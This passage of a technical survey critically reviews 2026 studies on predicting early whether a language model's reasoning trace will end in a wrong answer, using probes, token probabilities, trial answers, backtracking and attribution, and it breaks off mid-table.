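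Other comparisons suggest that probes have a small and inconsistent advantage over text classifiers. Afzal and colleagues used BERT, a language model that reads whole sentences, as their text classifier. Before the model being tested had written anything, the probes were 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points more accurate than BERT across six combinations of model and dataset. On one combination, BERT was ahead at every test point from 60% to 90% of the way through the trace. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also predicts success before the model starts writing. One task was to predict whether the majority of five answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B would be right on problems from AIME, a US maths competition. A word-count classifier scored 0.84 and a linear probe scored 0.77. For the 1.5B version, the probe scored 0.71 and the classifier 0.53.

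A gap of 0.20 is therefore a poor estimate of how much information the hidden states contain that the text does not. The probes score a few points higher than reasonable text classifiers, and sometimes lower. For someone who wants to detect likely errors rather than find information missing from the text, the stronger reason to use hidden states is that they require less compute, since a text reader that can check mathematics is usually another large model.

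### Reading more than one token

Zhang and colleagues trained their probes to judge intermediate answers rather than the final outcome, the target in the work described so far. They split each trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new approach, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract and grade the answer in each piece. The probe takes as input the last-layer hidden state at the end of the piece. They allowed the probe a small layer between input and output, but a purely linear probe often did best in tuning.

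The highest AUROC, above 0.9, was for a 32B model on AIME, but it came from only 104 answers to 25 problems. A more interesting test had a probe predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. For an 8B model on competition-style problems, the probe's accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. About 77% of this model's intermediate answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. But the AUROC also rose towards the end of the piece, which the base rate can't explain.

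These probes don't transfer reliably. One trained on grade-school maths scored 0.82 on problems of the same kind and 0.56 on logic puzzles. The probes also measure whether the answer a model has reached so far is right, and the model may still correct a wrong one. They are therefore better suited to stopping a trace that has already found the right answer than to forecasting failure.

A probe that reads one hidden state can miss evidence from earlier in the trace, so sequence probes read many. The simplest kind, used in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), takes the largest value of each feature over all the tokens and passes these values to a linear classifier. A brief spike early in the trace can still affect the forecast, but its position is lost. The confidence probe that Subhnil and colleagues used is a small transformer with about 16 million parameters. It takes one reading per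 step and learns how much weight to give each earlier step, so it can respond to the order of events.

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes Gnosis, a reader that uses the model's attention maps as well as its hidden states. The attention maps record how much each token draws on every earlier one. Gnosis compresses the last-layer hidden states of the whole trace to 192 positions and shrinks each attention map to a 256-by-256 grid. Small neural networks summarize the two inputs and combine them into a probability that the answer is correct. Because the compressed inputs always have the same size, Gnosis takes about 25 milliseconds whether the trace has 12,000 or 24,000 tokens. The training data came from about 14,000 maths problems, with two traces each, and 40,000 trivia questions.

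On competition maths with a 1.7B model, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95, or 0.92 when it used only hidden states or only attention maps. A probe on the final answer token, modelled on the one from Zhang and colleagues, had 0.86. Simply pooling the hidden states and feeding them to a small network gave 0.82. Reading more tokens therefore helped only when the predictor could learn how to combine them.

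Strong models that judged the text did nearly as well here too, and sometimes better. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained to score answers from their text, reached 0.90 on the same traces. On maths traces from another model, gpt-oss-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.92 by judging the text, compared with 0.85 for Gnosis.

Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis only on complete traces, yet it came close to its best accuracy after the first 40% of a trace. This is one of the more promising results for early warning, but the test was easier than live use. It measured position as a percentage of the finished trace and left out every trace without a valid final answer. That removed 7% of the 1.7B model's maths traces and 36% of an 8B model's. Many of these had probably hit the 12,000-token limit, and catching such traces early would save the most computation.

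### Forecasting that a trace will never finish

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* is about reasoning traces that run to the token limit without finishing. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished its reasoning on 113 problems and got 96.5% of them right. It ran to the limit on the other 87 and got only 11.5% right, so for this model, predicting whether a trace will finish is nearly the same as predicting whether its answer will be right.

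They ran the problems again and trained probes at nine positions from token 50 to token 300. At token 50, the probe's AUROC was 0.615, compared with 0.541 for a classifier that used seven surface features, such as repeated phrases and the model's uncertainty about its next token. Waiting until token 150 didn't improve the probe's AUROC, which was 0.608 at the best of the model's 28 layers. The probe beat the classifier at eight of the nine positions, and its average lead over all nine was 0.035. With only 200 traces, that lead could still be due to chance (p = 0.063).

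Even 0.615 may be too high. The team replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value because they considered a probe's direction arbitrary. But the training labels fix the direction, so a probe that ranks new traces backwards has failed. If the team made this correction separately in each test group of about 40 traces, a probe with no predictive signal would average about 0.58. The signal may also come partly from problem difficulty, since traces were more likely to run on for the later problems in each exam, which tend to be harder.

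In the rerun, the model finished 124 of the same problems instead of 113, even though it always took its most probable token and so should have produced the same traces. At least 11 problems changed outcome, perhaps because of tiny numerical differences between the runs. Where such small differences decide whether a trace ends, no forecast at token 50 can be very accurate. The team considers the probe too weak to deploy.

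### Settled is not the same as wrong

A probe can also appear to detect errors when it is actually detecting whether the model has settled on an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token's hidden state, to predict a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. On several DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, successful probes could predict the answer long before the reasoning ended, though most probes failed on the 14B model. In the pen trace, such a probe might output "2" after step 4, which would correctly predict the model's answer but give no information about whether 2 is correct.

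Such a probe can still get a respectable AUROC as a failure alarm. Take 100 invented traces, checked halfway through:

| | Ends right | Ends wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model has settled on an answer | 70 | 10 |
| Model has not settled | 5 | 15 |

A monitor that gives every unsettled trace a high score and every settled trace a low one has an AUROC of 0.77, counting ties as half. It misses all ten traces in which the model has settled on a wrong answer. Testing whether a probe does better requires comparing settled traces that end right with those that end wrong.

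Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, made a comparison of this kind with tool-using agents. They ran an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for documents. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the hidden state of the last token, $h_i$ for run $i$, and measured how similar the states were across the $n$ runs:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(h_i,h_j).$$

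The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction. High similarity suggests that the runs have settled into the same course, and the number of steps did vary less from run to run on questions with higher similarity (correlation −0.35). With only three partial runs per question, a monitor could predict whether the agent's behaviour would be stable or variable with an AUROC of 0.81.

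But similarity did not indicate whether the agent was right. It averaged 0.903 on the 62 questions that the agent nearly always answered correctly and 0.932 on the 21 where it was nearly always wrong and mostly gave the same wrong answer, but the two groups overlapped too much for the difference to be meaningful. The team also trained ordinary probes to predict whether a single run would be correct, and their AUROC ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. This failure is weaker evidence than it seems because the agent got 64 of the questions right in all ten runs and 23 wrong in all ten, so the extra runs added little for a probe to learn from.

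Comparing texts also explained most of the stability result. Runs that had retrieved similar documents behaved similarly, and the overlap between the documents' texts predicted stability better than the hidden states did (a correlation of −0.63). After Mehta and Datta controlled for that overlap, the hidden states predicted almost nothing. The link was also absent on the harder half of the questions.

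In a further experiment, the agent received an instruction at the third step to commit to a strategy. Average similarity between hidden states rose from 0.922 to 0.995, and the number of steps varied 28% less than with neutral text of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with neither. A monitor that predicted success from similar hidden states would have rated the runs with the instruction as the most likely to succeed, although they were no more accurate than the others.

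## Reading the forecast from token probabilities, trial answers and wording

Only someone who runs a model can read its hidden states. Customers of a commercial model get the text and sometimes the token probabilities. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tried to forecast failure from token probabilities, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro provided them for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The study left out Anthropic's Claude models because they provided none. A monitor without access to hidden states can use token probabilities where they are available, ask the model for trial answers, or read the wording of the trace.

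### Uncertainty about one token

Sort the model's probabilities for its next token from largest to smallest and call them $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ Three common measures of uncertainty are

$$\text{entropy}=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad \text{margin}=p_1-p_2,\qquad \text{NLL}=-\ln p_1.$$

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The margin is the favourite's lead over the runner-up, so a small margin means high uncertainty. NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, and it is high when even the favourite is improbable. (Elsewhere the term usually refers to the token that the model actually wrote. Thoria and colleagues apply it to the favourite.)

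Here are two invented distributions from the pen trace, one for the token after "10b + 54 −", where the model dropped the 6, and one for the word that opens step 4.

| | After "10b + 54 −" | First word of step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | "6" 0.73, "b" 0.27 | "So" 0.73, "Then", "Hence" and "Now" 0.09 each |
| Entropy | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Margin | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| NLL | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Entropy is higher for the choice of opening word, which doesn't affect the answer. The margin identifies the choice that matters, but only because that choice happens to be between two tokens. None of the three measures can distinguish doubt about the mathematics from doubt about the phrasing. At the position where the model writes "6" or "b", their values are the same whichever token it picks, so they reflect only the risk of a mistake there.

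To get a warning signal, the monitor averages a measure $s_t$ over the first $T$ tokens of the trace:

$$\bar s_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t.$$

If the trace is shorter than $T$, the average covers the whole trace. Averaging makes a single uncertain token hard to see. If one token has an entropy of 0.58 and all the others have 0.05, the average is 0.077 over 20 tokens but only 0.053 over 200, compared with 0.050 without the uncertain token. The maximum over the prefix doesn't shrink as the prefix grows, but a later choice between "So" and "Then" can replace it if its entropy is higher.

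### Two patterns of uncertainty

Thoria and colleagues gave a logistic regression ten such features, the average and maximum of each of five measures. The measures were the three above, the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability, and the share of candidate tokens nearly tied with the most likely one. They trained separate classifiers on the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and on the whole trace, with everything after the final answer removed. They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is roughly its average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing gets a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate.

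On some combinations of model and benchmark, the score peaked early and then fell. On others it kept rising to the end.

| Tokens read | 128 | 256 | 400 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, coding | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, competition maths | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The team calls the early peak a sign of committed failure, in which the model takes a wrong path early and stays on it. It calls the steady rise persistent uncertainty, in which the model never settles. The test that separates them is the sign of

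$$\Delta(T)=\text{PR-AUC}(\text{first } T \text{ tokens})-\text{PR-AUC}(\text{whole trace}).$$

In committed failure, $\Delta$ should be positive at some early $T$, a point the team calls the commitment point, and in persistent uncertainty it should be negative at every $T$. Of 23 configurations (combinations of model and benchmark, with some benchmarks split by difficulty), 14 fell into the committed group and 9 into the persistent group. The predicted sign held in all 14 committed configurations and in 6 of the 9 persistent ones.

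That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team used the same curves to assign the groups. A configuration counted as committed only if its best early window beat the whole trace, so $\Delta$ had to be positive in all 14. Picking the best of several windows also produces positive differences by luck. Only two full benchmark results, Gemma 4 31B on coding and Gemini 2.5 Pro on competition maths, had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The early window's advantage was 0.013 when pooled across the committed configurations. Token probabilities did worse than chance in two of the configurations that the team excluded, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.40.

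The Gemma result needs an explanation, because a longer prefix contains all the information in a shorter one and so should not make a forecast worse. If the uncertain choice comes early, the model then continues fluently from whichever token it wrote, and its later tokens look much the same in failing and successful traces. Including those later tokens dilutes the average, as in the example with 20 and 200 tokens. A classifier that received early and late averages separately could ignore the late ones. The peak is therefore good evidence that the informative tokens come early, but it doesn't establish that the model has committed to a path; testing that would require rollouts from before and after the peak.

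The two patterns also describe configurations of model and task, not individual traces. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, is in the committed group on competition maths but in the persistent group on grade-school maths. A monitor can use these groups to set how many tokens it averages for a given model and type of work, but not to identify which pattern a particular trace follows.

Committed failure is a problem for majority voting, which samples several traces, takes the most common answer and uses the share of traces that agree as a measure of confidence. If 9 of 10 attempts at the pen problem drop the 6 and end with 2, majority voting picks 2 with 90% agreement, and sampling more traces only makes the wrong answer look more reliable. The token probabilities in a single trace might still show some uncertainty where the 6 was dropped.

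The experiments give this argument little support so far. Thoria and colleagues sampled 15 traces for each of 198 graduate-level science questions from three models, one of them in the committed group. For all three, agreement predicted failure far better than token probabilities (PR-AUC of about 0.78 versus 0.42). Adding token probabilities to agreement raised the score by 0.026 for the committed model and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the persistent ones. One would expect the committed model to gain the most, because voting fails there, but it gained the least. All three gains are within the margin of error, however.

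### What confidence in a trial answer means

Token probabilities are easier to interpret when the tokens are an answer. To get a trial answer, the monitor copies the prefix, adds a phrase such as "The final answer is", and lets the model complete it. It then discards this side branch, and the model continues from the original prefix. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, do this each time the model writes "Wait". The side branches are short, and made up 2% to 3% of all tokens in a similar method from Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*.

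The two teams define confidence differently. For an answer of $n$ tokens, Hosseini and colleagues average the probabilities $q_j$ of the tokens in the answer. Li and colleagues use the entropy $H_j$ at each token, divided by its largest possible value with $K$ candidate tokens:

$$c=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n q_j \qquad\text{or}\qquad c=1-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{H_j}{\ln K}.$$

Suppose the model is interrupted in the pen problem and gives "2" a probability of 0.73 and "4" a probability of 0.27. The average-probability formula puts its confidence in 2 at 0.73. The entropy formula gives 0.16 if only those two tokens count as candidates, and 0.81 if there are 20 candidates and the other 18 have almost no probability. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore not comparable between studies that calculate confidence differently. Averaging over tokens can also hide doubt. If the first digit of a three-digit answer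 has a probability of 0.5 and the other two have 0.99, the average is 0.83, although the model is quite likely to give a different number.

Under either definition, confidence measures how firmly the model would give this answer if it had to stop now. This differs from the probability that the answer is correct. It also differs from the continuation value, because the model may still change its answer.

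### Why right traces settle and wrong ones fluctuate

Hosseini and colleagues tracked this confidence in Qwen3-4B on 60 AIME problems, with 15 traces per problem. In traces that ended with the right answer, it typically rose quickly and stayed high, and the model often kept writing long afterwards. It tended to go up and down in traces that ended wrong, which averaged over 25,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for the right ones.

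A likely reason is that once an answer has passed a check, the later text mostly repeats it, and each new trial answer can copy it from the prefix. After a mistake, a check or a second method tends to give a different result, so the trial answer depends on which result came last. This fits the team's most unstable traces, which included repetitive loops and repeated switches between answers. Problem difficulty probably contributes too, because the comparison pools different problems and a model settles on an answer sooner when the problem is easy.

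Low confidence at a single step is ambiguous, since the model may simply be exploring. Hosseini and colleagues therefore count unstable steps. Step $i$ is unstable if its confidence $c_i$ satisfies

$$2c_i-c_{i-1}<0.55.$$

The left side is what confidence would be at the next step if the latest change continued. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 projects to 0.4, so the step is unstable. A rise from 0.4 to 0.6 projects to 0.8, so it isn't. The warning signal at step $k$, which the team calls the degeneration score, is a weighted sum over the unstable steps so far:

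$$D_k=\sum_{\text{unstable } i\le k}\Big(1+\ln\frac{T_k}{T_i}\Big),$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens written by step $i$. An unstable step at token 1,000 adds 1 at first and 3.1 by the time the trace reaches token 8,000.

The score was higher on average for wrong traces from early on, and the gap grew. But the score rises with length even when no new step is unstable, and wrong traces are longer. When the team rescaled the weights to remove the effect of length, a stopping rule based on the score saved almost no tokens. Instability did contribute something beyond length, because the original score stopped wrong traces sooner than a fixed limit of 40 steps did at the same accuracy.

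### When a confident trial answer is wrong

High confidence at one step can be just as misleading as low confidence. Li and colleagues give the example of a long sum equal to 1997/2. The model's trial answers were 1, then 1997, then 998 with a confidence of 0.91. At the next step the model corrected its omission of the last term, and its trial answer became 1997/2 and stayed there. A monitor that predicted from the 0.91 that the trace would end right would have been correct, but a system that stopped the model at that point would have returned 998.

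Li and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on hard maths problems. It was 44% accurate when they stopped it as soon as its confidence at a single step was high enough, and 55% accurate when they let it finish its reasoning.

Their remedy is to look at the last five trial answers together. For each answer $a$ among them, they compute

$$S(a)=0.7\cdot\frac{\text{number of times } a \text{ appears}}{5}+0.3\cdot(\text{average confidence in } a)$$

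and accept an answer once $S(a)$ reaches 0.8, a threshold that comes with no guaranteed error rate. The answer 998 appeared once, so it scores 0.41. With these weights, no answer can pass unless it appears in at least four of the last five steps.

The rule filters out brief spikes but not stable mistakes. If the model drops the 6 in step 3 of the pen problem and every later trial answer is 2, the wrong answer passes easily. On the AIME and olympiad problems, the scores of right and wrong trial answers overlapped because the model sometimes kept giving the same wrong answer. Probes that detect whether a model has settled on an answer have the same weakness.

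### Whether the signal comes early or late

Studies from 2026 disagree about which part of a trace is most informative. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found that the end was. They sampled 128 traces for each of 3,600 questions from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and calculated a number for each token showing how concentrated the token probabilities were. They used a small neural network to predict from these numbers alone whether the answer was right. When the network received the numbers for only 64 tokens at a time, its predictions were generally better the closer those tokens were to the end. Its predictions were also generally better with the last tokens of a trace than with the same number of tokens from the start.

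Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, found that the first few steps of a solution provide most of the information this method gives about whether the answer will be right. After each step of a grade-school maths solution, Zhao had Qwen2.5-7B complete the solution five times and computed the entropy of the five answers, which is 0 if all five agree and 0.67 if they split three to two. Solutions in which the entropy never rose from one step to the next were right 68.8% of the time, and the others 46.8%, a gap of 21.9 points. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness. When Zhao used only the first two changes in entropy, the gap was 16.7 points, or 76% of the full gap.

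The two results conflict less than they seem to. The solutions in Zhao's experiment averaged only five steps and 235 tokens, so measuring the first two changes took 60% of the computation needed to measure the whole solution. "Early" here therefore means past the middle of a short text. Liu and colleagues measured position from the end, where the model is often stating its answer, but a live monitor has no way to identify the last 64 tokens in advance. The two studies also used different signals. A model can give its next word a high probability while its sampled answers disagree, or give it a low probability while they agree.

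The 76% is also unreliable. Only about 51 of the 290 solutions in that comparison had a rise in entropy during the first two changes, so the accuracy of that group is uncertain by about 14 points either way. Something also seems to have gone wrong in the run. The model solved 63% of the 300 problems, but about 90% when Zhao ran the full benchmark of 1,319 problems from which they were randomly sampled, and chance can't explain a difference that large. The accuracy gap between solutions with and without a rise in entropy was 11.5 points on the full benchmark and averaged 9.1 points in three repeat runs of 300 problems. It was larger on harder competition problems, where solutions without a rise were right 63.7% of the time and the others 30.4%.

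Length explains some of this, because a longer solution has more chances for the entropy to rise. In the 300-problem run, ranking solutions from shortest to longest worked as well overall as ranking them by entropy shape (error rates, averaged over all possible cutoffs, were 0.310 and 0.311). Entropy shape still predicted correctness after Zhao controlled for length, but only weakly.

Hosseini and colleagues found that confidence in trial answers separated right from wrong traces better at early steps than at late ones, because confidence also rises in wrong traces as they go on. Selection may explain part of this difference, since many right traces have already finished by the late steps, and the right ones still running are those in which the model hesitated.

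The useful comparison for someone building a monitor is between forecasts made after the same number of tokens, each using everything written so far. Thoria and colleagues made this comparison and found that the best point depended on the model and task, though the differences were mostly small.

### What each sentence does

A monitor without token probabilities can still use the text, for instance by recording what each sentence does in the reasoning and ignoring what it claims. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, tried this on Boolean satisfiability problems, where the model must decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a formula. For example, setting B to true satisfies both "A or B" and "not A or B". A solver program checks the answers, and the difficulty is easy to adjust, so they could pick levels at which each model was right 30%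 to 90% of the time.

Sourav and Balwani used text patterns to assign each sentence a role: planning, assigning values, verifying clauses, backtracking, finalizing or other. They then computed features of the role sequence, such as the share of sentences in each role, how often the trace returned to a recent pattern, and how varied the transitions between roles were.

In their main comparison, Sourav and Balwani compared 105 wrong traces from Llama 3 8B with correct traces from Qwen3-14B on the same problems. The wrong traces were shorter (an average of 40 sentences, compared with 60), had a larger share of verification sentences (61%, compared with 49%), and began to finalize sooner. They call this pattern premature verification collapse. But the two groups come from different models, which write differently whether they are right or wrong. Within each of the three models tested, the share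 of verification was slightly lower in wrong traces than in correct ones. The remaining difference was in backtracking, which was rare in all traces but more common in wrong ones. In Llama 3 8B, it made up 3.9% of sentences in wrong traces and 2.1% in correct ones.

For early warning, they combined the features into a score and raised an alarm when the score crossed a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each model using half of the problems. The results below are from the other half.

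| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median lead, in sentences | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.2% | 23 | Not reported |
| OLMo 2 13B | 78.2% | 17.5 | Not reported |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.7% | 0 | Not reported |

Without the false-alarm rate, these figures can't establish that the alarm works. A monitor that flagged 80% of all traces at random would also catch about 80% of the wrong ones. The false-alarm rate may well be high. Wrong traces from Llama 3 8B average about 40 sentences, so a lead of 23 sentences puts the typical alarm in the first half of the trace. But the score's AUROC for this model rose above chance only near the end. If the score barely separates right traces from wrong ones in the first half, an alarm that catches most failures there must also flag many successes. Sourav and Balwani acknowledge that a practical evaluation would need false-alarm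 rates and a comparison with simple signals such as length.

On formulas that no assignment satisfies, the role features gave almost no warning before the answer. The typical error was to claim that a satisfying assignment existed. With the whole trace, the features separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.91, even without the features tied to the answer. The AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 with only the sentences before the answer. The features were still useful for diagnosis, since they led to a prompt that corrected many of the errors.

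### Bursts of backtracking

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) examine backtracking, the one feature that held up within models, more closely in *The Shape of Overthinking*. They sampled 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model then scored each line of every finished trace from 0 to 100 by how strongly the line reconsidered earlier work. A line counts as a backtrack if its score reaches a chosen threshold. Backtracks that start within 500 words of each other form a burst. For instance, backtracks at words 2,000, 2,300, 2,600 and 6,000 make one burst of three and one isolated backtrack.

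An early backtrack does not suggest that a trace will end wrong. With a threshold of 50 or 60, about 80% of correct traces had at least one backtrack, and the first typically came sooner than in wrong traces (after about 2,500 words on the 2024 problems, compared with 3,500). Wrong traces kept backtracking, averaging 4.0 bursts of two or more backtracks on the 2024 problems, compared with 1.2 for correct traces. Wrong traces had more of these bursts in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark tested.

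Much of the difference in burst counts, however, comes from length. The median wrong trace on the 2024 problems had 14,898 words and the median correct one 5,752. Dividing the average number of bursts by these medians gives about 0.27 bursts per 1,000 words for wrong traces and 0.21 for correct ones. On the 2025 problems the rates are almost equal, at 0.23 and 0.22, and for the same model on science questions the rate is slightly higher in correct traces. This rough calculation suggests that bursts come at a similar rate in both groups and that wrong traces have more of them because they are longer.

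The clearest difference that length doesn't explain is at the end of the trace. On the 2024 problems, backtracks made up nearly 10% of the lines in the last twentieth of wrong traces, compared with under 2% in correct traces. Again, a live monitor can't detect when a trace has reached its last twentieth.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also tested a rule that a live monitor could use. The rule drops traces whose backtracking suggests failure after a fixed number of words. They compared it with a cutoff that keeps only traces shorter than that number of words. Each cell gives the accuracy of the remaining traces on the 2024 and 2025 problems. With no filter, accuracy was 73.2% on the 2024 problems and 64.5% on the 2025 problems.

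| Words read | Length cutoff | Backtracking rule | Traces dropped by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10.0% / 6.7% | 73.5% / 64.5% | 21.7% / 27.0% |
| 5,000 | 45.7% / 35.9% | 68.2% / 60.2% | 64.6% / 49.1% |
| 8,000 | 71.9% / 54.4% | 73.9% / 64.1% | 42.7% / 45.2% |
| 12,000 | 80.6% / 71.7% | 79.4% / 69.3% | 26.8% / 35.0% |

The pair concludes that the rule works best between 2,000 and 8,000 words, where it beats the length cutoff by a wide margin. But it doesn't beat using no filter there. At 2,000 words it drops more than a fifth of the traces, and the rest are no more accurate than the full set, so it does no better than dropping traces at random. At 5,000 words, filtering lowers accuracy.

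The length cutoff probably looks so bad because of how the study scored it. The figures of 10.0% and 6.7% are exactly 3 and 2 out of 30 problems. The study would get these figures if only a few problems had any traces that short, those traces were all correct, and every other problem counted as zero. The same scoring may explain part of the dip at 5,000 words. At 12,000 words the backtracking rule finally beats no filter, by 5 to 6 points, but the length cutoff beats it by 7.

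## Reading the forecast from attribution over time

Attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to something the model wrote. The most direct method is to hide one part and see how much less likely the output becomes. In step 2 of the pen trace, the model writes "70". Suppose it gives this token a probability of 0.98, and hiding the words "70 pens in all" lowers that to 0.02. The contribution of those words is the drop in log-probability, ln 0.98 − ln 0.02 = 3.9. Hiding "A teacher" might lower the probability only to 0.97, a contribution of 0.01.

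A single measurement of this kind is weak evidence about whether the trace will fail, because a model can rely on the right words and still make a mistake with them. A monitor can instead track how attribution changes from step to step. If the model keeps changing what it relies on, it may not have found a workable approach.

### Estimating attribution at every step

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, tried this with models that reason about images. They divide each image into 16 to 128 regions, such as objects or blocks of text. The contribution of region $k$ to a reasoning step $S$ is

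$$\Delta_k(S)=\sum_{t\in S}\big[\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid x_{-k},\,y_{<t})\big],$$

where $x$ is the image and question, $x_{-k}$ is the same input with region $k$ hidden, $y_t$ is a token in the step and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Measuring this exactly takes an extra run of the model for every region, so an image with 50 regions needs 50 extra runs per step.

Their shortcut uses the attention weights that the model already computes. Each layer has several sets of these weights, called heads. For each head, they average the weights from the step's tokens to a region. This gives a list of numbers for the region (1,152 of them in one model), and a weighted sum of the list estimates the region's contribution. They learned the coefficients of that sum by hiding 32 random sets of regions in each of 2,000 examples and measuring the actual effects, which took about 4.5 hours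 on one GPU.

The estimates explained 65% of the variation in the real effects. The rank correlation between estimated and real effects averaged 0.70 to 0.72 across four models, about the same as much slower methods and well above the 0.40 for raw attention weights. But random scores, which should average zero on this measure, got about 0.30, possibly because the test hid several regions at once. Any set of positive scores would then predict a larger effect when more regions were hidden, and this would also account for part of the 0.70.

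### A path through the image

Kang and colleagues treat the contributions at each step as a point in space and follow it through the trace. Suppose the pen problem came with a photo of the packs and a receipt, and these two regions contributed as follows in two invented traces.

| Step | Trace A: packs, receipt | Trace B: packs, receipt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
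| 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Tortuosity is the distance travelled divided by the straight-line distance from start to end. Trace A moves steadily from the packs to the receipt, so its tortuosity is 1. Trace B goes back and forth and has a tortuosity of 9. If it had stopped after step 3, it would have ended where it started and its tortuosity would have been infinite, so the measure can be unstable. Concentration measures how much of the attribution falls on only a few regions. Trace B is highly concentrated at every step, even though the region keeps changing.

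Tortuosity averaged 13.7 in 1,500 successful traces from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and 25.4 in 1,500 unsuccessful ones. The other three models showed similar differences. The groups overlap a lot, since the standard deviations (12.0 and 26.1) are about as large as the averages.

As a forecast, tortuosity reached an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.69 after 30% of the reasoning, apparently on yes-no questions about objects in images. That is well above chance but far from reliable. Like many of the probe tests, this test measured progress as a fraction of the final length, so longer traces contained more steps at the 30% mark.

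The number of steps could explain much of the signal. If each step moves the point in a random direction, the distance travelled grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the distance from start to end grows only with the square root of that number. A trace with four times as many steps then has about twice the tortuosity without being any more erratic. The observed difference in tortuosity is a factor of 1.9. Kang and colleagues don't compare traces with equal numbers of steps or test how well the number of steps alone would predict failure.

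They report a second signal, which appears even earlier. In traces that end right, the estimated contributions match the real ones about equally well throughout. In traces that end wrong, the match gets worse after about 20% of the reasoning. To use this signal, a monitor would have to measure the real contributions, which requires the extra runs that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

The drop may also have causes other than an error in the reasoning. The team trained the estimator only on traces that ended right, and they acknowledge that it may be less accurate on other traces. A model may also stop using the image when it starts to calculate. The real contributions would then all be close to zero, leaving little variation for the estimator to predict.

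### Fixation and wandering

The team looked more closely at 3,000 examples from POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object appears in an image. They separated hallucinations, where the model reports an object that isn't there, from other wrong answers, which they call reasoning failures.

| Outcome | Average tortuosity | Average concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5.6 | 0.209 |
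| Reasoning failure | 9.4 | 0.196 |
| Hallucination | 8.0 | 0.228 |

They describe reasoning failures as wandering, because attribution is spread out and keeps moving between regions. They describe hallucinations as fixation on a single wrong object, but "fixation" is too strong, because attribution in hallucinations was only slightly more concentrated than in correct traces and followed a more winding path.

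The differences in concentration are also small. The standard deviation within each group is almost 0.06, nearly twice the gap between the two kinds of failure. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen hallucination has a higher concentration than a randomly chosen correct trace only about 60% of the time.

The direction of the effect isn't settled either. On 2,000 image captions, higher concentration correlated with more severe hallucination (rank correlation 0.46), which supports the idea of fixation. But when discussing individual cases, Kang and colleagues report that attribution for hallucinated text is often diffuse, and they suggest using diffuse attribution to detect it. A monitor can't treat both high and low concentration as signs of hallucination, so anyone who wants to use this signal should first check which one predicts hallucination on their own task.

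### Checking a written step from its graph

Attribution can also describe the computation inside the model. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) first replaces the MLP in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder. A transcoder approximates the MLP's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as multiplication.

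An attribution graph shows how these features influence one another. Its nodes are input tokens, active features and possible output tokens, and each arrow between them is weighted by the strength of the influence. After the model has written a step, the method traces influence backwards from the output and keeps the parts of the graph that account for most of that influence (80%, for example). It then summarizes the graph in a list of numbers, including how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they are connected. A classifier built from decision trees uses the list to predict whether the step is correct.

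The team tested it on logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and grade-school maths problems. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong steps:

| Task | Graph classifier | Best method using output scores | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
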